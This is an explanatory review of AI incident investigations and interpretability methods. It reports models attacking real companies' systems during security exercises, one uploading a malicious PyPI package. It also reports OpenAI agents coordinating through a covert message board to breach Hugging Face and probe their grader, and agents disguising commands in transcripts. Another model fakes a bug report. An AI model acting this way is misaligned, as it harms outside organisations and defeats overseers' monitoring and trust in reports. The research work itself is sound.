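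In its first report, on July 30, Anthropic said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. The models had repeatedly written this in their reasoning. In its fuller assessment, Anthropic says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed.

The company had the full transcripts and could still run the models. Its investigators read the chain of thought, paused the transcripts to ask the models questions, and reran the models from edited transcripts. They also used natural language autoencoders and a lens that measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually precede a particular word. They examined three of the four incidents in depth. The edited transcripts produced the clearest differences between the models:

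| Model | What the investigators changed | What happened in the reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Added signs that the internet was real | It wrote that the target might be real in 88% of reruns instead of 11%, but still acted in about 45% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Stated outright that the host was live on the public internet | It never continued by the original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated alternative |
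| Internal research model | Nothing | It backed off within ten actions in 5.5% of reruns |
| Internal research model | Began its reasoning with a statement that the target was real | It backed off every time |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the target was an established business | It engaged the target in 67% of reruns, compared with 69% before |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Added a banner denying permission | It engaged the target in 23%, mostly just to read data |

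Mythos 5's incident worried Anthropic most. The model read that someone at the fictional company regularly installed a Python package whose name nobody had registered. It uploaded a malicious package under that name to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One of these systems leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter a real company's live database.

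Investigators showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the transcript in isolation, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly described its evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic takes this difference as a sign of biased reasoning. But part of the difference arose because the evaluators had mistakenly told the original model that it had no internet access, and the fresh copies saw the evidence without that context.

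The edited transcripts provide stronger evidence because the false statement stayed in place. Signs that the internet was real changed what Mythos 5 wrote much more than what it did. A reminder about which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time when placed immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time when placed three turns earlier. The model's own recent activity seems to have led it to disregard an instruction it would otherwise have followed.

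The internal readings were less conclusive. In 234 actions, the model's reasoning described the environment as simulated, but in 44 of them (19%) the autoencoder's descriptions suggested that it was real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model's statements didn't fully match its internal state, because the autoencoder's descriptions can contain invented details. Anthropic found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest.

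Mythos 5's conduct therefore doesn't fit neatly into either forensic category. The model had considered that its plan might do real harm, so its conduct was not simply a mistake, but the evidence doesn't establish that it knew it was attacking real systems. Anthropic calls the behaviour misaligned because of the model's biased reasoning and reckless persistence with the task.

The internal research model broke into a neighbouring system, then recognised the name of a real company and stopped. Its transcript looked more reassuring, but the reruns suggest that stopping was partly luck. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have about a 43% chance of stopping within a hundred actions. If its decisions were strongly linked, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which case is closer to the truth.

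Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was included in the exercise. Evidence that the model lacked permission made a difference, but further evidence that the company was real made almost none. The attack was therefore closer to a careless mistake. When the investigators asked who had authorised it and whether that authorisation covered a real company's system, the model acknowledged every time that its actions weren't permitted.

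In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a faulty command kept it running. The model then broke into another organisation's machine. Anthropic found this case later and has made only a preliminary assessment.

Anthropic also searched for a cause in Mythos 5's training. Milder forms of biased reasoning appeared in 1.7% to 3.4% of the model's training episodes. They didn't become more common as training went on, which counts against the idea that training consistently rewarded them. The company had removed some exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy.

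To test the effect of such exercises, the researchers took a copy of Mythos 5 from the middle of training and trained it further on a broader set of them. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, the new version averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Removing the exercises probably contributed to the problem, but Anthropic did not identify a single root cause.

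### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Anthropic's investigators could test their explanations on the models involved, but outside investigators of a larger incident at OpenAI could not. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face during ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must use a specified software flaw to capture a flag. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) describes what two researchers from the independent evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research established in six days at OpenAI's offices.

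METR had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. It also questioned OpenAI staff. About 95% of the agents it studied were copies of one model, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal research prototype not intended for release. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted this model after the incident, so METR could not rerun it or ask it questions. According to OpenAI, its own researchers couldn't either.

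The records were detailed enough to reconstruct what the agents did. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they all used the same service for installing software. One agent found that it could create directories there whose names other agents could read, and it used a directory name to ask for help. Roughly 1,200 agents used this improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

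The transcripts also helped explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the required way. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without solving the tasks, but they believed the grader would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained this way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the grader worked. OpenAI's grader made no such check, and the calculated flags would have passed.

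The agents' written reasoning points to an aim other than stealing answers, which someone who saw only the intrusion might have assumed was the goal. It also shows that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the others. If this reasoning reflects their motives reasonably well, the agents meet the definition of misalignment more clearly than Mythos 5 does.

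The transcripts were not entirely reliable. Some agents had developed a way to make one command appear in the transcript while another ran. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. The cases it found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out more skilful uses. Most transcripts were also missing a small amount of activity.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model. The same model ran about 5% of the agents under investigation. The analysis agents made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. For example, one didn't make clear that a disguised change to a private Hugging Face repository was malicious. METR noticed no deliberate deception by the analysis agents, but isn't confident that it would have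 noticed any.

OpenAI set the dates for the investigation and agreed on the questions with METR. The scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether the agents would have done something worse, and a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. METR concludes that impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat. The transcripts support this, but nobody could run the same model on only solvable tasks to test it.

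Anthropic later built a simplified simulation of the attack. None of its production models attacked the imitation Hugging Face, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that it had trained to exploit flaws in grading did so in 38% of runs. This makes such training a plausible cause of the real incident but can't establish that it was the cause, because the model and the environment were both different.

### When written reasoning is not enough

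In all these investigations, researchers got many of the explanations they tested from the chain of thought. The forensics researchers argue that it would be hard to replace, even with a tool that could perfectly answer any yes-or-no question about a model, because someone would still have to think of the right question. Few people would have guessed that Opus 4.5 made up search results because it thought it was under attack. If future models reason in a form that people can't read, investigators will need another source of hypotheses, and natural language autoencoders are one candidate.

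Readable reasoning can also mislead. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitoring systems, which reviews transcripts after the fact, would have caught Mythos 5. The system flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the written reasoning led the system to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and kept only the actions and their results, the system flagged about half.

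A capable model that intended harm could act only where an innocent explanation was available. The forensics researchers expect misalignment to be especially hard to prove in such cases, partly because so many earlier alarms have had benign explanations. They hope that even an investigator less capable than the model could build a case by testing it in many altered situations, but they don't expect this to work against a superintelligent model.

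A model may also have no single motive for what it did. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, whose comments the post draws on, suggests that one circuit could drive an action while another represents disapproval of it. The forensics researchers try to avoid this difficulty by defining motives as simple factors that help explain a model's behaviour across many situations. That definition may be enough to predict what the model will do next, even if there is no clear answer to whether it knew its action was wrong.

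## When do these methods find things that are not there?

A model's written reasoning can mislead an investigator, but so can the investigator's own methods. Neuroscientists have worried about misleading methods for longer than AI researchers have. Two of their experiments, one on a dead fish and one on a computer chip, show how such errors arise.

### The dead salmon

Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner. They showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. An MRI scan divides space into small blocks called voxels, and the researchers tested whether each voxel's signal differed between the photographs and periods of rest. A voxel with no real response had a one in a thousand chance of passing their threshold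 of *p* < 0.001. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed, including a cluster in the salmon's brain cavity.

Chance alone would produce about eight such voxels on average (8,064 × 0.001). The actual number can easily be higher because neighbouring voxels share noise, so false positives come in clumps. Many researchers guarded against this by ignoring small clusters, but in the journal version, Bennett, Baird and colleagues cite a simulation in which pure noise nearly always produced clusters of ten or more voxels at a threshold of 0.005.

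The general problem is easiest to see with round numbers. Suppose a researcher runs 10,000 independent tests where there is nothing to find, with a threshold of 0.1%. The expected number of false finds is 10,000 × 0.001 = 10, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. There are two common corrections:

- The researcher can divide the threshold by the number of tests. With a threshold of 0.05 / 10,000 = 0.000005, the chance of even one false find is about 5%, but weak real effects will also fail.
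- The researcher can limit the expected share of finds that are false. If 90 real effects pass along with the 10 false ones, that share is 10%.

With corrections of either kind, the salmon had no active voxels, even when the researchers relaxed the limit from 5% to 25%.

Most brain-imaging researchers already made such corrections. In *NeuroImage*, 193 of 260 relevant papers from 2008 used them, though only 9 of 42 researchers at one conference poster session did. In Live Science's *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People*, Bennett explains that he wanted to persuade the minority who didn't correct their results to start doing so. The same arithmetic applies to AI models. If an investigator tested each of the two million features in one of OpenAI's autoencoders for a link to some behaviour, about 2,000 would pass a 0.1% threshold by chance.

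### The microprocessor

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) describes a problem that better statistics would not have solved. Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a chip used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64 that engineers understand completely. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed its wiring, so Jonas and Kording could simulate all 3,510 transistors and record each one without error. They treated the start-up of three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours".

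They first damaged the chip by forcing one transistor at a time to stay on, then checked whether each game still drew its first frame. Damaging any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and damaging any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Another 186 transistors each stopped exactly one game. These belong to simple parts, such as adders, that only one game happened to need during start-up, but a careless analyst might call one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor".

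They had similar trouble with recordings. Some transistors switched on more often when the latest pixel on the screen had a certain brightness, much as some neurons respond to particular sights. But the researchers knew that the five transistors they presented as examples had no direct role in setting the brightness. A method for detecting influence between regions correctly found that the registers, which store numbers, affect the accumulator, which holds results, but it missed the reverse influence during Pitfall. Another method reduced the whole chip's activity to six patterns, some of which matched the clock and the signal for reading and writing memory. These matches were real, but they didn't explain how the chip processes information.

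An engineer would say that the chip repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out on the numbers in its registers and stores the result. None of the analyses produced this description, even from perfect data, partly because starting a game uses many parts of the chip at once, so the damage never isolated a single computation. The methods also examined single transistors or averages over regions, whereas the chip is a hierarchy in which transistors form logic gates and logic gates form adders. Jonas and Kording add that better theories would have helped. Someone who already knew that processors contain adders could have searched for one.

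### Explanations of random networks

In their review of AI interpretability, Méloux and colleagues argue that the field's methods can find things that are not there, much as an fMRI analysis once found apparent brain activity in a dead salmon. Their main evidence comes from networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Attribution methods, which highlight the parts of an input that most affected the output, can still produce plausible highlights after researchers randomise a network's weights. Probes, sparse autoencoders and causal methods that match a network to a proposed algorithm have also produced explanations of random networks.

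The review includes a test on BERT, an older language model. The team trained a probe at each layer to tell positive from negative sentences, using 1,000 sentences from film reviews. Every probe did much better than guessing. The team then repeated the procedure on 20 copies of BERT with random weights, and at no layer did the trained model's probe do significantly better than the probes on these copies.

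A random network can carry information about sentiment because it still gives each word a consistent vector. Its activations differ between a review that contains "terrible" and one that contains "wonderful", so the probe can learn from its labelled examples which is which. Unlike the salmon's response, which was noise, this information is real, but it comes from the text and is not evidence that BERT learned to recognise sentiment.

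The test works as follows:

*p* = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (number of random copies + 1)

With 20 random copies, the lowest possible *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048. If even one copy matches the trained model, *p* rises to 2/21, or about 0.095, so a layer passes the usual 5% threshold only if it beats all 20. The sentiment result is therefore weak evidence that BERT learned nothing relevant, especially since BERT's advantage over the random copies grew in the later layers.

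Other findings passed the test. Probes for parts of speech did better on BERT's middle layers than on the random copies, though by a much smaller margin than over a simple baseline. Probes for the location of named places did better on the final layers of Pythia-160m, a small open model, than on the random controls. For these controls, the team kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them, so the comparison measured what those layers had added.

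Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on ordinary Pythia models and on randomised versions, and had a language model write a description of each sampled feature. The language model then used the description to judge whether the words marked in a passage were ones that activated the feature. For the larger models, descriptions of features from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones. Scores fell close to chance in a control that gave each occurrence of a word a new random vector, which fits the idea that consistent word vectors are enough for a good score.

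The descriptions of random networks were often accurate. For example, one feature responded to the word "papers" and was described as doing so. A feature that responds to a single word is easy to describe, so it can score well without reflecting anything the network learned. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while in random networks they still responded to only one or a few. Heap and colleagues conclude that trained models have more abstract features, but that the average score doesn't show this.

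Comparing a trained model with a random network doesn't show whether the trained model uses a concept that an MRI-style method finds in it. The model may represent the concept far better than the random network does and still not rely on it for the task at hand, as with Claude's "Spanish" representation. Researchers still have to intervene on the representation to find out.

### Features that depend on the training run

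A sparse autoencoder can also score well while missing most of a network's features. Nobody has a complete list of the features in a real language model, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026). On average, 20 features were active at a time, and some were much more common than others. The researchers trained four types of autoencoder, each with room for exactly 3,200 features.

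All four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features. The fourth, TopK, which limits each input to a fixed number of active features, recovered 43%. The autoencoders mostly found common features, because a rare feature contributes little to the total reconstruction error. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while one of the other types recovered 3 out of 3,200.

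The team then turned to real models, mainly a version of Google's Gemma 2 with two billion weights. They compared ordinary autoencoders with constrained ones, in which either the encoder or the decoder had to keep its random starting values or stay close to them. The scores were similar:

| Test | Constrained | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy of feature descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
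| Detecting known concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making targeted changes to the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The constrained autoencoders were not entirely random, because their other parts could still learn. In one version, the feature directions could also move, as long as their cosine similarity to the starting direction stayed at or above 0.8. A direction of length 1 can then have a learned component of up to 0.6, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The results therefore show that the standard tests are too easy to pass, but not that trained features are as meaningless as random ones.

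Autoencoders trained on the same model can also learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same model with the same data in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. They matched the two autoencoders' features as closely as possible, and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's. For Meta's Llama 3 8B, the two autoencoders shared only 30% of their roughly 131,000 features. For Pythia-160m, they shared 42%, and even with nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others.

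Many of these unmatched features were still interpretable. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description was accurate. Two autoencoders may divide the same activations into different but equally sensible categories, so the disagreement doesn't make the features false. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a set of features as a useful way to divide the activations, rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

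The amount of disagreement between training runs depends on the method. Features overlapped more after longer training and less in larger autoencoders. The older ReLU type was more consistent than TopK, even though TopK did best on the artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues, so consistency between runs is a poor substitute for checking whether an autoencoder has found the right features. For safety work, the greatest danger is relying on a negative result. A developer who finds no feature related to deception in one autoencoder might have found one in an autoencoder from another training run.

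### Mistaking damage for function

In an autopsy-style examination, investigators may remove part of a model to see whether a behaviour disappears. If removing a component stops a model from attempting blackmail, the component might represent the threat, or the model might need it to write any coherent plan, much as a game on the chip needed an adder. Investigators can tell which by checking whether the model still performs well on unrelated tasks.

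The opposite mistake is to dismiss a component because removing it changes nothing. Other components may have taken over its function. McGrath and colleagues, whose work Méloux and colleagues review, call this compensation the "hydra effect".

Replacing activations avoids some of these problems but introduces another. Makelov and colleagues showed that replacing part of an activation can switch on a pathway that is normally dormant. To see how, suppose an activation has two numbers, (*a*, *d*), and the model's output depends only on *d*:

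1. The first number, *a*, is 1 when a concept is present and −1 when it is absent. The second, *d*, is always 0, so the output is the same either way.
2. A researcher suspects that the diagonal direction, (1, 1), represents the concept. On average it does separate the two cases.
3. The researcher takes the activation without the concept, (−1, 0), and replaces its component along the diagonal with the one from (1, 0). This adds (1, 1) and gives (0, 1).
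4. Now *d* is 1, and the output changes.

The experiment appears to show that the model uses the concept, although *d* never changes in ordinary operation. Replacing the entire activation would have revealed the mistake, because changing it from (−1, 0) to (1, 0) has no effect on the output. Wu and colleagues replied to Makelov's team that explanations found this way can still be useful for predicting and controlling a model. That may be enough for someone who only wants to change the output, but explaining why the model acted as it did requires finding the pathway it used.

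### Many circuits for one behaviour

Mechanistic interpretability is also open to a problem that careful experiments may not remove, which is that several different algorithms can fit the same network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to list every possible circuit. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to compute this, including:

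- (*A* or *B*) and not (*A* and *B*)
- (*A* and not *B*) or (*B* and not *A*)

Both give the right answer for all four possible inputs, but they take different intermediate steps.

The researchers ran each part of the network as if it were a complete network, and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to assign a logical operation to every neuron in each circuit. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, more than 45,000 in total.

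One neuron can have several interpretations because somebody has to decide which activations count as "on". Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when inputs *A* and *B* are both false, 0.5 when one is true and 0.9 when both are true. With a cut-off of 0.3, the neuron computes "*A* or *B*", but with 0.7 it computes "*A* and *B*". When several neurons allow such choices, the possible interpretations multiply.

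The team also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching the same network for places where each could be implemented. To test a match, they changed an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network and compared the outputs. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and the team found 159 ways to match them to the network. This is troubling because interventions are supposed to distinguish the network's real algorithm from others that give the same answers.

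The problem grew with network size. When the researchers increased each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. The problem shrank when they trained a network on several logical operations at once, perhaps because this left less spare capacity. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the final layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

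These counts may exaggerate the practical problem. Some of the circuits may differ only by a connection that hardly matters, and a language model performs so many tasks that it may have room for fewer alternative circuits. Méloux and colleagues accept that they studied toy networks, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models should demonstrate it. They also question whether a unique explanation is always necessary. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. Similarly, two accounts of a circuit are equally good for a developer as long as they agree about what the model will do.

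### Better tests and cleaner interventions

In their dead-salmon review, Méloux and colleagues consider random-network controls a very low bar. They propose treating an explanation as a simplified model of the network and scoring it on a stated set of questions:

error of explanation *e* = average over questions *q* of *D*(network's answer to *q*, *e*'s answer to *q*)

Here *D* measures how far apart two answers are. A question might be "What is the output for this input?" or "What happens to the output if this neuron is set to zero?" Researchers must choose in advance which questions matter, what kinds of explanation they will consider and how they will measure error. If exactly one explanation has the lowest error, the problem is *identifiable*, meaning that enough data could in principle single out that explanation. If several tie, more data of the same kind won't distinguish them. For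 example, the two XOR formulas above tie on every question about outputs, so only questions about intermediate steps could distinguish them.

This framework helps show which claims an experiment can support. The effect of replacing a given component on a given set of prompts has a single correct value. It is harder to establish that the mechanism is located in that component, because other components might be able to perform the same function.

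It also gives researchers a reason to test rival explanations directly, as they did in the Dallas example by swapping Texas for California. They can test an explanation on new kinds of input, as OpenAI did with its bracket-counting circuit. Many explanations that fit the original lists would not have predicted the failure on longer ones.

Explanations should also come with estimates of uncertainty. Researchers can repeat an analysis with different data, settings and random starting points, and report how much the result changes. Méloux and colleagues also suggest Bayesian methods, which assign a probability to each candidate explanation and update it as evidence arrives. If the evidence can't separate two candidates, both keep a substantial probability, and researchers can look for the experiment most likely to distinguish them.

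Exact, repeatable experiments on neural networks remove much of the measurement noise that produced the salmon's response. Defenders of interpretability can argue that neuroscience is a poor guide, because interventions on networks are far cleaner than those on brains. But Jonas and Kording had almost the same advantages when they studied a chip. They could disable every transistor individually, which they note is cleaner than the damage possible in a brain, and they still learned little about how the chip worked.

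But Jonas and Kording's experiments were cruder than the best work on language models. They could damage the chip but not choose which code it ran, and they thought controlling the code would have made the damage much more informative. AI researchers can choose the input word by word and swap one representation for another, as they did with Texas and California. This makes a proposed explanation easier to test. Jonas and Kording expected the same to be true of the brain, but they thought there were so many possible explanations that finding the right one would be harder than testing it.

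## Do internal readings catch what the transcript misses?

A reading can pass all of these controls and still be useless to an investigator who could have learned the same thing from the transcript. *Anthropic found a hidden space where Claude puzzles over concepts* (Heaven, 2026) describes one such case from the work on the Jacobian lens. Researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to find a bug in a large code base. It failed, so it decided to plant a bug and report that instead. As it changed course, the words "panic" and "fake" appeared several times in the lens. But the model had also written in its chain of thought that it would add a deliberate bug and pretend to have found it, so anyone who read that passage could learn about the fake without the lens.

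Researchers measure what a tool adds by comparing investigators who have it with investigators who don't, on the same cases. They call the difference the tool's *uplift*. The comparison only works if the researchers know the right answers, which they rarely do for ordinary behaviour.

### Auditing games

One way round this is to run an *auditing game*, in which researchers train a model to have a quirk they have chosen and to hide it, and auditors try to discover what it is. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave teams different kinds of access to a model and had them search for its planted objective. In later games, the auditor is often an AI agent that plays with and without a given tool. AuditBench (2026) tests auditing techniques on models with hidden behaviours.

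Tools that read activations do well in these games. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) describe the uplift from these tools as clear, but suspect that planted quirks are unusually easy to find. In one game, a model has a secret word it must not reveal. An auditor can succeed by listing the concepts that are active just as the model's turn begins and looking for any that appear nowhere in the conversation. The secret word stands out because it comes from training rather than the prompt. Similar strategies work on the models from the 2025 game.

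The results also depend on how researchers plant the quirk. A model that researchers have deliberately given a flaw is called a model organism, and Szablewski and colleagues call this dependence a "model organism lottery". Narrow training can also leave traces that show up even on unrelated text, a worry Neel Nanda shares in *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*. He was still very impressed that the Jacobian lens could reveal the hidden aim of a model trained to please its graders, a problem that had taken many researchers a while to solve.

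Anthropic has also given the Jacobian lens to an automated auditing agent. According to Nanda, the lens did moderately better than sparse autoencoders and about as well as natural language autoencoders in some settings, but much worse on cases of language switching and reward hacking. The answer key was uncertain because it relied on conclusions researchers had reached with natural language autoencoders, so a correct answer that contradicted those conclusions would have lost points.

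### Sparse autoencoders against linear probes

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing sparse autoencoders on the practical task of detecting when a user wants help with something harmful. They and many others had worked on sparse autoencoders for years, and reasoned that a valuable tool should already do something simpler methods couldn't.

They trained their detectors on 4,046 harmful requests and ordinary instructions given to Gemma 2 9B. Some of the harmful requests came with jailbreaks, which are additions meant to get past a model's safeguards. Other prompts contained harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as a word count. The main test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and innocent requests that did not appear in the training data.

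The team expected the autoencoder to do better on these unfamiliar prompts. A linear probe can use every number in an activation, so it can pick up accidental patterns in its training data. A detector restricted to a few meaningful features should be less likely to do this.

They scored each detector by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. Detectors with about 20 features fit it and did well on new prompts of the familiar kind, but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar set. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

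Part of the problem was that the autoencoder lost information. A linear probe trained on its reconstructions instead of the original activations had an AUROC 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the unfamiliar prompts. The team could not say whether better autoencoders would fix the rest. Harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simple concepts in the model, or it may be a combination that these autoencoders failed to learn.

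The autoencoder did help the team find a fault in their data. One of the features that best separated the two kinds of training prompt responded to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. The team corrected this and other formatting differences before training the final probes, so the linear probe's excellent score is partly due to the autoencoder. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simpler methods could expose such faults about as well. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they write that promising results for autoencoders repeatedly disappeared once they had worked hard on the baseline. Their study and the team's share two authors, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, so the two are not fully independent.

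After these results, the DeepMind team made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. It planned instead to compare models before and after training, and to study models deliberately trained to deceive and models that reason at length. But later in 2025, several of its members published Gemma Scope 2, a new set of autoencoders for Gemma 3.

This comparison tested two ways of reading activations against each other, but not against simply reading the prompt, where the harmful request was usually visible. The result supports using linear probes, which take little compute, for problems that developers can name in advance and illustrate with thousands of examples. It provides little evidence about problems that nobody has thought to label.

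### Testing the tools on unplanned behaviour

Karvonen and colleagues wanted cases in which nobody had planted the behaviour but the right answer was still available. They built a system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), which automates much of the procedure for investigating incidents. It has four steps:

1. The model under study answers tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
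2. An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviours.
3. The investigator runs 5 to 15 experiments on each behaviour. In each one it edits the prompt, collects new responses and measures how far the rate of the behaviour has changed.
4. A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain an animation script. The script contained a function, randomNum(max, min), that multiplies "max" by a random number between 0 and 1, rounds down and adds "min". So randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. The parameter names had misled it. When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b" and left the arithmetic alone, Gemma misstated the range in only 1 of 30 responses.

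The researchers base their claims on the measured results rather than the written explanations, many of which are probably incomplete or partly wrong. Each claim is that a particular edit would change the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They count a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and leave out those in between. The false claims are still plausible, because the investigator thought them worth testing. After the team removed vague, confounded and unrepeatable cases, 1,294 claims about Gemma remained.

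A second agent then estimated the probability that each claim was true. In the baseline condition, it saw only the transcript and the claim. In the other conditions, it could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder from Gemma Scope 2. The agent could not edit the prompt or alter the activations, because that would have come close to running the experiment whose result it was predicting.

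The table gives the AUROC for three different agents:

| What the agent could use | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| Transcript and natural language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool helped any agent do better than it did with the transcript alone, and two made Gemini considerably worse. The researchers tried to overturn this result by varying the number of calls and the number of tokens the agent could read, and by having Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the instructions for each tool. They also repeated the test on a second model, Qwen3-8B, and on a reasoning model, and the tools didn't help there either. All four researchers had helped develop activation oracles, and three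 had also worked on natural language autoencoders, so a bias against the tools is an unlikely explanation.

### Why the tools did not help

The agents did use the tools' output. With the randomNum script, the natural language autoencoder described the model as "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which pointed the agent towards the misleading names. In another case, Gemma wrongly explained a fragment of code as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation. The agent at first thought the surrounding code had caused the mistake, but the descriptions mentioned the trick at every token of the explanation and never mentioned the surrounding code. The agent then correctly concluded that Gemma had memorised the association between the fragment and the trick, and would make the same mistake with the fragment alone.

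Other descriptions misled the agent. A user with access to a set of Twitch tools asked what kinds of goals streamers set, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the goals of "xqc", a famous streamer. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool, and the behaviour stopped when the investigator changed that setting. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to famous streamers, so the agent decided that the default didn't matter. Without the descriptions, the agent had noticed that "xqc" appeared nowhere else in the prompt and had leaned towards the right answer.

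Each claim says that some feature of the prompt drives a behaviour. The tools nearly always described both the feature and the behaviour, but an agent could usually find both in the transcript. It still needed the causal link between them. The researchers searched the natural language autoencoder's output for explicit statements of that link and found them for 3 of 479 true claims, or 0.6%. When they included every token of the transcript, not just those the agent had chosen to read, the figure rose to only 1.2%.

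Weaker hints were more common. The researchers found at least one for 47% of true claims, but also for 30% of false ones. Alone, the hints predicted the answers with an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.77 for the transcript on the same claims. Adding them to the transcript-based predictions improved the AUROC by only 0.001, so the agent already had nearly all the information they contained.

The tools also made the agent more likely to say that an edit would have no effect. With the natural language autoencoder, the agent's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true claims. In some of these cases, the agent found no sign of the proposed cause in the descriptions and took this as evidence against it.

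Defenders of these tools, including Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, often value them as a source of hypotheses. The CHIVE team doubts that researchers are short of hypotheses. They took four published cases in which the natural language autoencoder had suggested a cause, including the English prompts that Claude answered in Russian. They described each behaviour to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 without giving the cause, and asked for the five most likely explanations. In every case, the published cause was among the model's first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. The test may slightly overstate the models' ability, because the people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers and could have unintentionally included telling details.

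Nanda, however, writes that he would not have thought of prompt injection as the reason Claude Opus 4.5 invented search results without the Jacobian lens, which suggested it. The CHIVE researchers did not include that case in their evaluation. They expect a leading model to come up with a roughly correct explanation of almost any behaviour within 10 to 100 guesses. If they are right, the main difficulty is choosing among the guesses, which is the skill their evaluation measures.

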